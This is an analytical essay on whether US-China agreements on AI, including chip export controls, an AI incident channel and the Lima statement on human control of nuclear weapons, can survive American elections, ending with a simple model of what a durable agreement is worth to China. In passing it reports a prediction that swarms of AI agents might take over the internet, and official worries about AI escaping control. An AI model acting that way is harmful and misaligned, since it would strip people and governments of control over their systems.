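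A fairer test of the claim that Washington never relents is whether a president ever gave China something that most of Washington thought would weaken the American position. Trump did so when he approved H200 chip sales to China, so the claim is false. Within days, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee introduced a bill to give Congress oversight of such sales (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval*, 2025). The committee's senior Democrat had just proposed banning them (Roy, *House Democrats Introduce Bill to Ban US AI Chip Sales to China*, 2025).

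The reaction in Congress supports a weaker claim, that relief provokes attempts to reverse it. In February 2026 Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, planned a joint Senate bill against some chip sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). Three chip measures then went into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval they needed agreed to include them in the final text. One of them would bar sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

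The bill is not yet law, and the White House has successfully opposed a similar measure before. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, the Senate passed an earlier measure requiring chipmakers to serve American customers first, but negotiators dropped it after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. Even if the new ban passes this month, its minimum term would end in mid-2028, before the next president takes office. It would also leave exports of the H200, a chip on which the US has already eased restrictions for China, to case-by-case licences.

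The executive branch withdrew some relief without waiting for Congress, through the November rule on computing power rented abroad. The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Asked about the split among his officials, Trump said one side wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup", and that both views were acceptable.

Stan (2026), in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, describes an unwritten bargain behind the trade truce: Washington holds off on new technology curbs, and China keeps exporting critical minerals. The Chinese foreign ministry said the new US chip rule "runs counter to the consensus" between the two sides. If so, the US broke a promise of restraint while the president who made it was still in office.

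### Which way elections count

On this view, the 2028 election matters much less for the restrictions than for relief from them. Politicians in both parties have tried to stop the chip sales that Trump approved, so a successor from either party would face pressure to end them. Trump made a similar point to Xi in Shenzhen, perhaps unintentionally. According to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), he predicted that the two countries would stay out of trouble while he and Xi were running them, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

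A future election could help China or hurt it, as past ones have. Zhu and Ling's timeline starts with Trump's first inauguration because his victory ended the older policy of engagement. After his second victory, he approved sales of the H200 to China. The evidence supports only the claim that relief from the restrictions depends far more on who is president than the restrictions themselves do.

Whether an agreement on AI safety would last then depends largely on what the United States would give up. Lu and Cai wrote in October 2025 that official cooperation would be extremely hard to achieve under Trump. Seven months later he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue, although it has barely met. A channel for reporting AI incidents does not slow American companies down, so a later president would have little reason to scrap it under Lu and Cai's rule. A joint limit on how fast companies may develop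 AI would look like the kind of obstacle they expect Washington to remove.

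## The view that agreements are worth making despite elections

Several Chinese scholars know this record well and still want Beijing to make agreements on AI with Washington. Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argue that AI endangers both countries whoever is president, so either American party will have reason to deal with China on it. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University and Jia Qingguo of Peking University see an opportunity in Trump, who is more willing to bargain with China than most of Washington is.

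The two arguments lead to different advice. If Americans negotiate because of the danger, China can negotiate with any president and need not hurry. If they negotiate because of Trump, China has until January 2029 to reach a deal, and the qualities that make him unusual are also a reason to doubt that his successor would keep it.

### Dangers that any president would face

Xiao argues for continued dialogue in an essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from the Tsinghua centre. As AI systems act more on their own and become harder to understand, a government may be unable to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack, and in a crisis it might retaliate for an accident. Xiao also worries that AI will let small groups, or even individuals, do harmful biological work that once required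 a state laboratory.

A president elected in 2028 would inherit both risks, and some of the models involved would be Chinese and outside the reach of American law. Even a president hostile to China would therefore have a reason to want a working channel to the Chinese government.

Sun concludes that Washington recognises the need to engage China on AI "regardless of whether a Democratic or Republican administration is in power". Sun's evidence is that both governments spoke of further cooperation on AI after the Busan meeting of October 2025, although Trump had replaced Biden and competition had not eased.

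The Busan meeting is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The White House presented it as a trade deal, and Sun infers a whole party's outlook from a general sentence about cooperation. Later events have strengthened the argument, because Trump agreed to AI talks in May 2026 and again in September. But he is only one Republican, and the party's next candidate may see China differently.

The parties' common ground is also fairly narrow. Biden and Trump have both been willing to talk to China about AI risks, but only Biden showed much interest in international rules. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told the wider summit there that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

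Sun's proposals mostly fit within those limits. On military AI, Sun proposes that the two governments build on principles they have already accepted and leave technical cooperation for later, because neither will open its nuclear systems to the other and promises about those systems are hard to verify. There is more room for agreement on civilian AI, for example on common ways to grade risks such as a loss of control over advanced systems.

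Xiao worries less about elections than about agreement between the American parties. Treating China only as a rival may win support from both parties, Xiao writes, but it leaves less room for cooperation on shared risks. This is a problem for the argument from shared interests, because politicians in both parties gain by looking tough on China, even though both parties have an interest in avoiding an AI disaster. An election changes neither fact, so Beijing cannot tell from the danger alone which interest will guide the next president.

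### Wu's grand bargain and Jia's fragile opening

Wu, one of China's best-known specialists on the United States, wants much more than an AI agreement. *The Case for a Grand Bargain Between America and China* (Wu, 2025), published in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*, proposes a settlement covering trade, technology, Taiwan and the running of international institutions. The United States would loosen its export controls and take civilian companies such as Huawei off the Entity List. China would buy more American goods and ease its own controls on rare earths. The essay mentions AI once, as a subject for strategic dialogues alongside nuclear weapons, space and cyberspace.

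Wu thinks Trump is the right partner because he does not view China in ideological terms. Biden described the contest with China as one between democracy and authoritarianism, whereas Trump praises Xi as a strongman and wants the major powers to respect one another's interests.

The essay does not explain what would hold the next president to the bargain, but the history it recounts suggests an answer. Wu describes two earlier resets, Richard Nixon's opening to China in 1972 and Bill Clinton's decision in the mid-1990s to support China's economic modernisation. The first lasted through five presidents from both parties, until the Soviet Union collapsed, and the second lasted about two decades. In both cases later presidents continued the policy because they found it useful, which is about as good a precedent for durability as China could hope for. But by Wu's own account, engagement collapsed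 in Trump's first term, when a new president decided that it no longer served the United States.

Wu recommends that the two sides begin with economic questions, then use the trust they gain to take on regional security and institutional reform. In May 2026 he told Chinese state television that the countries also needed working bodies for trade, diplomacy, security and exchanges between their peoples. He called this "institutionalising" the relationship. Yuxuan Jia, who is not the Jia of this section, translated that interview and others from the same week in *Wu Xinbo on Trumps's China visit* (2026).

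Some of those bodies now exist. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that Bessent described a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment in a speech on 10 November, and said the two sides had agreed to identify $30 billion of goods in each direction for lower tariffs. Working in phases also lets China gain some benefits before Trump leaves, but it puts the hardest questions last. Wu published his essay three years before the end of Trump's term, and the two governments are still working on economic issues, so the later phases may well fall to a president who never agreed to the plan.

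Wu's forecasts have grown more optimistic. In September 2025 he described American policy as a "big trend" of rivalry, backed by both parties, with "small cycles" of easing within it. China Focus' *China's Strength* (2025) records his estimate that the current easing would last a year, "two at most". He said he could not see beyond three years, partly because of the 2028 election. By May 2026 he was telling interviewers that stability could last three years or more.

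At the Beijing summit, the leaders adopted a new description of their relationship, "constructive strategic stability" for short. According to Wu (2026), in *Sino-US relations after Xi-Trump summit*, the Americans suggested "strategic stability" and the Chinese added "constructive". Wu sees the new description as a move from a "tactical" truce to something more lasting.

Descriptions of this kind have a poor record of surviving elections. In 1997 Clinton and Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, said they would build toward a "constructive strategic partnership". George W. Bush campaigned against that phrase, calling China a "strategic competitor", and dropped Clinton's wording once in office. Clinton's trade policy fared much better. Congress had voted in 2000 to give China permanent normal trade relations, and China joined the World Trade Organization in Bush's first year. Wu concedes that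 there were earlier hopeful descriptions and says the test is whether the two sides act on the new one.

One interviewer raised the concern that Trump had repeatedly changed course on China in his first term. Wu replied that China was now stronger and more experienced, that Trump had learned from the failure of his 2025 tariffs, and that further meetings would keep relations improving. Of these reasons, only China's strength would still apply under another president. Wu emphasizes it heavily, saying that China won the improvement in relations through struggle rather than American goodwill.

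He had developed that thought in a January interview with a magazine published under China's foreign ministry, published in translation by Pekingnology as *Wu Xinbo Says We Are Witnessing Yet Another Turning Point* (2026). Wu called Trump a catalyst for changes in American strategy that began before him and involve both parties. He said more and more Americans realise that they cannot hold China down and will have to coexist with it. If he is right, a bargain with Trump would suit the next president too, and Wu's argument becomes a version of Sun's. But he said only that this view might "gradually" become a consensus, and the chip bills now before Congress suggest that it has not done so yet.

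Jia, who sits on the standing committee of China's main political advisory body, is more guarded. In February 2026 he called the state of relations a "fragile stability". In *A rare opening for steadier China–U.S. relations in 2026*, Jia (2026) attributes the opening to Trump's influence over Republicans, who have not openly resisted his approach to China even though it goes against a long-standing hard line in Washington. Jia estimates that about 70% of Republican voters support Trump, so he can make or break the careers of lawmakers and officials who might object.

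This explanation is convincing, and it gives reason to doubt that the opening will last. Trump's successor might want the same policy but lack the influence over the party that protects it. One of Jia's examples shows how much depends on Trump himself. In May 2025 the State Department prepared to revoke the visas of some Chinese students, and the plan stopped only after Trump said publicly that they were welcome.

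Jia lists five threats to the opening, none of them the 2028 election: hardliners in the government, Congress, agencies carrying out the old strategy from habit, American allies, and Taiwan. He does cite one sign that a friendlier policy could outlive Trump, a Chicago Council on Global Affairs poll in which 53% of Americans favoured friendly cooperation and engagement with China. But a bare majority in one poll gives little protection to a candidate who supports such a policy.

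Jia advises rebuilding trust through a few specific projects, and he names rules for AI as a possible place to start. He also wants an unofficial channel between the two leaders to explain moves that either side might mistake for provocation.

The 2026 summits have not produced a grand bargain. Brookings' *Trump, Xi, and the false hope of a grand bargain* found no consensus among people around Trump on what the United States should want from one. The leaders have agreed on smaller things, such as tariff cuts, the two boards and the AI dialogue. A harder test will come in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Wu predicted in 2025 that if Democrats won the House, both parties would use China against each other.

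### Human control of nuclear weapons

The best available test of the argument from shared interests is a promise that a Democratic president made to Xi and a Republican one inherited. Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the election, and spoke of "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Those words are identical in the two governments' summaries, which Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) prints together. The leaders signed nothing, and neither summary includes a way to verify compliance.

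Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden’s Meeting* (2024). The United States, Britain and France had already promised the same thing in 2022, so China was the one that changed its position. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) notes that this was the first time China had made the commitment, and that it did so when the US president was about to leave office.

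Xi still had doubts about American promises. In the Chinese summary of the same meeting, he tells Biden that "a man cannot establish himself without credibility" and that the United States would damage trust if it always said one thing and did another. Yet he reached an understanding with a president who had nine weeks left in office. That is useful evidence that an approaching change of president does not stop China from making agreements. The evidence covers only agreements that require little of China, since the statement did not oblige it to give up a weapon, admit an inspector or reveal how its nuclear forces work.

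The statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not AI in the warning systems that leaders rely on to know whether an attack is under way. A leader who orders a launch because a faulty model detected missiles that weren't there would still be a human in control. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Sun suggests instead that experts break the path to a launch into steps and identify the risks at each one, so that the two sides can agree on red lines.

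Trump's government has not renounced the statement, but it did not renew it in the outcomes it agreed with China in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) does not repeat the sentence on nuclear weapons. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in Shenzhen deals with nuclear war but does not mention AI.

The understanding on military AI that Bessent announced after Shenzhen is broader than the Lima principle. Even his narrowest wording covers that principle without naming it, because a nuclear strike is a major military operation. According to Reuters, he added that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

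The 2024 statement therefore still stands, as part of a wider understanding that has only been spoken. If a dispute over nuclear weapons arose in 2029, a Chinese diplomat could quote the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), although it is now on an archived copy of Biden's website. On other military uses of AI, the diplomat could cite only a television interview with a former Treasury Secretary.

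China has been cautious about those other uses as well. According to the American summary from Lima, the leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese summary has no such sentence, and Xinhua's account of Shenzhen does not mention the understanding that Bessent described. The Americans have thus twice reported a broader agreement on military AI than China put in writing. Chinese officials may prefer short summaries, or they may want to avoid committing themselves on autonomous weapons. Either way, a future American president who dropped the broader understanding could fairly say that Beijing had never published it.

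The survival of the nuclear statement helps Sun's argument only a little, because hardly any president would want to hand the decision to a machine, and Trump had nothing to gain by withdrawing. It supports the view that a promise can survive a change of party when both governments would have behaved that way anyway.

### Twenty-eight months without official talks

If both American parties saw a need to discuss AI with China, officials should have met again sooner after the Geneva session of May 2024. The next AI dialogue was not until September 2026, twenty-eight months later. Trump was president for the last twenty of those months, during which AI advanced quickly and the risks that worry Xiao grew.

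This is the main objection to the argument from shared interests, and it is serious. Biden's officials share the blame, but the change of administration clearly made things worse. Wu, who is friendlier to Trump than most, writes that Trump cared mainly about trade and fentanyl at the start of his second term and had almost no interest in setting up dialogues with China at several levels. His neglect was enough to end the Geneva talks without a formal rejection.

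Supporters of this view reply that a Republican president who had revoked his predecessor's AI order still returned to AI talks with China. He agreed to a dialogue within sixteen months of taking office, with no election in between to force the change. Chinese officials welcomed the dialogue, as the Express Tribune reported in *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

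It is less clear whether the old dialogue survived or a new one replaced it. The first page of the Tsinghua collection says both that the leaders agreed to "launch" a dialogue and that the two countries had announced its "resumption". China's commerce ministry called the September session the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The interest in talking survived the change of party, but the new host and more senior negotiators make the current dialogue look more like a replacement than a continuation.

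The difference between promises that require regular action and those that don't matters most to Beijing when it decides which kind to seek. The nuclear statement, made six months into the gap in talks, survived the rest of the gap because nobody had to do anything to keep it. A promise to exchange test results every few months would have lapsed.

The new channel for AI incidents is closer to the second kind, because it works only if someone in each capital answers. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

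Unofficial contacts continued through the gap. The Tsinghua centre and Brookings have held fourteen rounds of talks on AI and international security since October 2019, under Trump, Biden and Trump again, and have published reports on what each side means by common AI terms. These are Track II talks, between experts and former officials, so they do not show that governments keep their word. But when the two governments started talking again in 2026, some people in both countries had already spent years working out what to discuss.

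## The view that doubts about elections are not what holds China back

Xiao blamed Beijing as well as Washington for the twenty-eight months that passed between official talks on AI, saying that Beijing had never set out a clear agenda of its own. China may not want much from an AI agreement. If so, it would put little into one even if it knew that every future US president would keep it.

American negotiators need to know whether Beijing holds back because it expects the US to reverse its commitments after an election. If so, a firmer promise should bring more cooperation. If not, an administration could spend years winning 67 Senate votes for a treaty and get nothing extra from China.

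### Reasons that would outlast any guarantee

Hass lists four reasons for Beijing's caution towards Trump, one of which is doubt that his policies will last. The other three would apply even if a president could bind every successor.

One thing holding China back is confidence. China made Trump retreat from his 2025 trade war, and in 2026 it got through the energy shock of the Iran war by relying on its reserves, renewable power and varied suppliers. Chinese commentators now describe the two countries as equals in a "strategic stalemate". A government that expects to be stronger in a few years has little reason to settle now. Hass thinks Beijing wants to concede as little as possible in exchange for calm and use the time to become more self-reliant.

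China's purchases during Trump's visit in May fit this view. Beijing signalled that it would buy 200 Boeing aircraft, not the 500 that Americans had anticipated, and its pledges on energy and farm goods were also low. Worry about the next president cannot easily explain a small order for crops, which ship within months. But these purchases mainly please Washington, so they show how little China will spend on goodwill. It might concede more in return for protection from an AI disaster.

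Another reason is that Beijing may trust American actions more than Trump's compliments. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The administration has also restricted imports of Chinese drones and robots, and is working with partners to rely less on Chinese materials. Hass is inferring what Chinese leaders think, but Chinese officials have made similar complaints. CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026) reports that in April the foreign ministry told Washington to stop "technological coercion", after an American accusation about AI companies' intellectual property.

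A firm promise on AI safety would leave all of that in place. If the United States wants China's help on safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" asked Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institute, in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

The last reason is that Xi is busy at home. He faces a slow economy, high youth unemployment and heavy local government debt, and is preparing for a fourth term at the Communist Party congress in autumn 2027. His anti-corruption campaign has also left fewer people to negotiate. Hass cites a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, of 101 senior military officers dismissed or missing since 2022, about half of the top ranks. Officials who fear the next purge rarely propose anything bold,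 and an agreement on military AI would need some senior officers to take the initiative.

Timing allows a rough test of this explanation, because the party congress comes about fifteen months before the next American inauguration. If Xi's domestic worries are the main obstacle, Chinese officials should become more active on AI once the congress is over. If the American election is the main obstacle, they should become warier of long-term commitments as it approaches.

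### Suspicion of American calls to slow down

Chinese commentators gave a different reason in the weeks before the Washington summit, arguing that Americans who want to slow AI down are really trying to protect an American lead.

Their main evidence was an essay that Dario Amodei of Anthropic published on 12 September 2026. Amodei urged AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with the call to slow down.

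The essay also openly argued for staying ahead of China. According to ABC News, Amodei warned of "grave danger" from a Chinese lead and wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Chen Qingrui's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), an article in the *Global Times*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed. But he also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

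A *Global Times* editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua argued that American companies had become nervous as they watched Chinese models improve: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them a decisive edge. Both thought that American officials who rejected a slowdown also wanted to keep China behind.

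Similar suspicions were circulating before Amodei wrote. Asia Times (2026) quoted Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong province, who expected the September talks to produce only "toothless risk management clauses" and no relief from export controls. Chen did mention an American election, but it was the November 2026 midterms. Chen thought that Trump was courting China to help his party and that Washington's containment policy would become more obvious after the vote.

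Chen's forecast was fairly accurate, since Washington tightened its chip controls soon after the midterms. But Trump's call for "joint guardrails" also came after the vote, which suggests he was not courting China only to help his party.

The polemics reflect a serious worry that AI governance could favour the country already ahead. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, told Chen Qingrui that AI governance should not become a way to "lock in existing technological advantages". Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, finds the same fear among Chinese strategists. According to *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, he thinks they distrust agreements with a technologically stronger country, partly because of the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century.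 Some Chinese also fear that sharing safety data would expose their technical secrets.

For anyone who worries that a joint limit on AI development would hold China in second place, a lasting agreement would be worse, because a limit that no later president could cancel would hold China there for longer. Washington could therefore lose Chinese support by making its promise more reliable.

How much China would lose from a slowdown depends on how far behind it is. Qi cites a Stanford report that put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%. With a gap that small, a slowdown would lock in a small American lead, but China has more to lose because it is the one catching up.

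The suspicion that a slowdown is meant to contain China has some basis in Amodei's essay, which ties the slowdown to an American lead. But the essay is weak evidence of what Washington was asking of China, because Trump rejected calls to slow down the next day and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Ma and Li count both wanting to slow down and refusing to slow down as containment, so no American position could reassure them.

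Not everyone close to the Chinese government shared their view. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that week that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

### Two answers from the foreign ministry

China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to Amodei on 14 September, saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presents this as his answer to the calls for a slowdown, which makes it sound as though the ministry thought the dangers of AI were exaggerated.

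Guo was probably objecting at least as much to talk of a Chinese threat as to warnings about AI. Guancha's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026) ("China responds again on AI risk") prints the question, in which a Reuters reporter also asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. In the Chinese text, the phrase that Xinhua translated as "fear-mongering" is closer to "spreading threat narratives of every kind".

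A Bloomberg reporter followed up on 15 September, asking Guo to explain his position and how China judged risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons. Guo took a softer tone, saying that the faster AI develops, the more important it is to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", as translated in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He pointed to a new version of China's AI safety framework, released the day before, but he did not address biological weapons directly and neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

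Other parts of the government were also worried about AI. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that the minister of state security had just published an essay on six main risks, including a threat to the political regime. But a government that fears for its own rule may prefer tighter control at home to an agreement with Washington.

Guo said that no single country or company could solve the problem alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. He did not mention American elections, which were also absent from the ministry's earlier statements on the AI dialogue.

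### Whether China keeps its own promises

Many Americans think China is the less reliable partner. Their best-documented example is the "phase one" trade agreement of January 2020, in which China promised to increase its purchases of American goods and services above 2017 levels by a total of at least $200 billion over two years. The increase was to be $76.7 billion in 2020 and $123.3 billion in 2021, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *Bown*.

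That made a total of $502.4 billion, but actual sales came to $288.8 billion (The Jakarta Post, 2022). Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute, a Washington research centre, calculated that China had bought 57% of what it promised. *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* (Bown, 2022) takes its title from the fact that two years of purchases at the 2017 level would have come to about $302 billion, more than China actually bought. China came closer to its target for farm goods, buying 77% to 83% of the promised $80 billion, according to Agri-Pulse.

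In the first year of the 2020 trade deal, American exports of the goods it covered fell more than 40% short of the target. Trump was still in office, so the shortfall began before any change of president. iTiger's *US launches investigation into China's compliance with 2020 trade deal* reports that Beijing blamed COVID-19, which was spreading as the two sides signed. This defence has some merit, and Bown himself concluded that governments should not make deals they cannot fulfil when something unexpected happens. But he thought the pandemic "only partly to blame" and said China had never been on pace to meet its commitment, in remarks quoted by the South China Morning Post.

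The dispute can still be used politically. On 24 October 2025, less than a week before Trump met Xi in Busan, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR 2025) announced an investigation into whether China had kept the phase one agreement. It opened the investigation under Section 301, the law behind Trump's first-term tariffs on Chinese goods. The agreement has its own chapter on settling disputes, but the law firm Baker Botts (2025) pointed out that the US notice did not mention it. Beijing could fairly ask why it should negotiate such procedures if Washington does not use them.

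Purchase targets are a weak guide to whether AI commitments will last. Meeting the targets depends on prices, demand and what thousands of companies decide to buy, but keeping a promise to respond to an alert about a runaway AI model depends almost entirely on the government that made it.

The rare-earth terms of the 2025 truce are a closer comparison, because the Chinese government decides who may export these metals, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Xi agreed in Busan to restore the flow of rare earths and magnets, but Hass reports that American officials have since complained that China is "only partly meeting its obligations". He gives no figures for the shortfall, so the cause could be anything from slow paperwork to deliberate restriction of exports.

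The two governments also described the promise differently. The White House announced that China would issue general licences for rare-earth exports to American users. China's Commerce Ministry said only that it would suspend its October 2025 controls for a year and work out the details. China could therefore do everything its ministry described and still break the promise the White House announced. Beijing, in turn, complains that the November 2026 chip rule broke Washington's side of the truce.

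China has also broken off talks to punish Washington. It ended climate discussions in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Another crisis over Taiwan could lead China to cut off the AI incident channel too, whoever is US president.

### What would tell the explanations apart

If fear of the next president is what holds China back, Beijing should prefer exchanges that finish before January 2029, such as both sides handing over test results on the same day, to deals in which China acts first and the United States does its part later. It should also put more effort into arrangements that work without the United States.

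If the other explanations are right, those protections against cancellation should make little difference, though the content of the deal could still matter a lot. China would respond to more chips if it resents export controls, and might respond to better timing if its leaders are distracted.

China has invested in arrangements that do not depend on Washington. It hosted the launch of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026, according to CCTV Finance's *China’s Proposal” Opens a New Chapter in Global AI Development and Governance* (2026), and Asia Times counts AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world. A government worried about American reversals would do this, but so would a confident one that wanted to write the rules itself. The new organisation therefore does little to show whether doubts about US commitments are driving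 China's choices.

A preference for quick exchanges would be ambiguous too, because China might want them if it distrusted Trump as much as his successor. Negotiators could learn more by offering the same terms for two years and for ten, with backing from Congress for the longer version. China would choose ten years if it feared a reversal, but if it feared being locked into second place, it would choose two or ask for an easy way to withdraw.

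Washington has made no such offer on AI. CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China agreed to talks in May. The talks require China to give up almost nothing and it can leave them at any time, so it would have had good reason to accept them whichever explanation is right.

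## How an expected reversal lowers the value of an agreement

Washington has never offered China a choice between a short AI deal and a long one, so nobody has seen how much Beijing would concede for durability. A simple calculation can at least show how much a rational government should care about durability, and for which kinds of agreement.

The commitment problem that sank the revival of the Iran nuclear deal can arise in any bargain between governments. Both sides may intend to keep a deal when they make it, but no court or police force can hold them to it later. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* describes a school of research on how states cooperate with no government above them.

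Scholars usually model the problem as a game called the prisoners' dilemma. Suppose the two governments agree not to build a certain kind of AI cyberweapon. With the example scores from *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (McGillivray and Smith, 2000), each side gets 3 if both keep the deal and 2 if both break it. If only one side breaks it, that side gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each side therefore gets one point more by breaking the deal, whatever the other does. So both break it and get 2, although they would have got 3 if both had kept it.

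The deal can survive if the game is repeated. If a single breach ends cooperation for good, a government that cheats scores 4 once and then 2 in every later round, while a government that keeps the deal goes on scoring 3. Keeping it is the better choice for any government that values next year's gains at least half as much as this year's. Governments must be more patient if cheating would bring more. A secret head start in AI, for example, might look as tempting as a payoff of 10 points instead of 4. A government would then have to value next year's gains at 87.5% or more of this year's to keep the deal.

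Elections add another difficulty because one president makes the promise and another will later be tempted to break it. Even if Trump intends to keep an agreement and Xi believes him, Xi can infer very little from that about what a different president will want in 2030.

### What the agreement is worth to China

Suppose China signs an AI agreement in January 2027. It immediately gives up something worth $C$, perhaps by closing a military project. At the end of each year that the agreement holds, China gains a benefit $b$, such as American warnings about dangerous models. China values a gain next year at 95% of the same gain today (a discount factor of 0.95). A new presidential term begins in January 2029 and every four years after that, and the agreement survives each inauguration with probability $q$. Once it ends, it never returns. The numbers are illustrative.

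No inauguration threatens the gains for 2027 and 2028, which are worth $0.95b + 0.9025b$, or about $1.85b$, at the time of signing. The four years from 2029 to 2032 would add another $3.18b$, but only if the agreement survives the first inauguration, so China should count them as $3.18qb$. Each later term is worth $0.8145q$ times the one before it, where 0.8145 is four years of discounting. Adding up all the terms gives the agreement's value before China subtracts its cost:

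$$V = b\left[1.85 + \frac{3.18q}{1 - 0.8145q}\right]$$

| Chance of surviving each inauguration ($q$) | Chance of surviving the first three | Value to China | Worth signing if $C = 5b$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $19.0b$ | Yes |
| 0.8 | 51% | $9.2b$ | Yes |
| 0.5 | 13% | $4.5b$ | No |
| 0 | 0% | $1.9b$ | No |

The third column also shows the most that China should be willing to give up for the agreement. The value falls steeply at the top, where a drop from certainty to an 80% chance of survival removes more than half of it. The agreement faces that risk every four years, so by early 2037 it is about as likely to have ended as to be in force. If China has to give up $5b$ to sign, it should do so only when $q$ is above about 0.55.

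The bottom of the table shows that an agreement requiring China to give up less than about $1.85b$ is worth signing even if Beijing is certain that the next president will cancel it on the first day. The dialogue, the incident channel and the Lima statement on nuclear weapons are all below that threshold.

The election matters so much in this example because China makes all its concessions at the start. If it made a smaller concession each year and could stop as soon as the United States stopped, the agreement would be worth joining at any $q$, provided that China gained more each year than it gave up. A low $q$ would still make the agreement less valuable.

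### If a reversal leaves China worse off

In the example so far, an American withdrawal only ends the benefits. A real withdrawal could also leave China worse off than if it had never signed. For example, China might have shown American experts how its models fail, or held off building data centres while American companies kept theirs. After the withdrawal, China could build the data centres, but it would have lost time, and it could never take back what it had shown the experts.

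Call this extra loss $L$, and suppose China suffers it once, when Washington leaves. The expected loss, in January 2027 terms, is

$$L \times \frac{0.9025(1-q)}{1-0.8145q}$$

At $q = 0.8$ the expected loss is about $0.52L$, much more than the 20% chance of a reversal in 2029 might suggest, because the same risk recurs in 2033, 2037 and so on. With $L = 10b$, this loss of about $5.2b$ cuts the agreement's value from $9.2b$ to about $4.0b$, which is less than the $5b$ that China would give up to sign. China would now need a $q$ of at least 0.82, up from 0.55. At $q = 0.5$ the agreement's value falls below zero, so China should refuse even if signing meant giving up nothing.

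Beijing could therefore be quite optimistic about the next president and still turn down a deep agreement. China's worry that sharing safety data would expose technical secrets concerns $L$. Assurances about the 2028 election would have to be very convincing to address that worry on their own, and an American negotiator might do better to offer terms that limit the damage.

### Gains that do not depend on Washington

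Suppose an agreement led Chinese companies to test whether their models could help people make biological weapons. China would still benefit from safer models at home after the United States withdrew. If all of China's gains lasted like this, and it lost nothing else when Washington left, the agreement would be worth $19b$ whatever the value of $q$. If half of them lasted, the agreement would still be worth about $10.4b$, twice what China gave up for it, even if the next president was certain to cancel it.

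If China could get these gains alone, however, most of the $19b$ is the value of the testing, not of the agreement. The agreement adds only what China would not otherwise have done, or would have done later or less well. Climate policy is the natural place to look for gains of this kind, and chips are the natural place to look for gains that Washington can take away.

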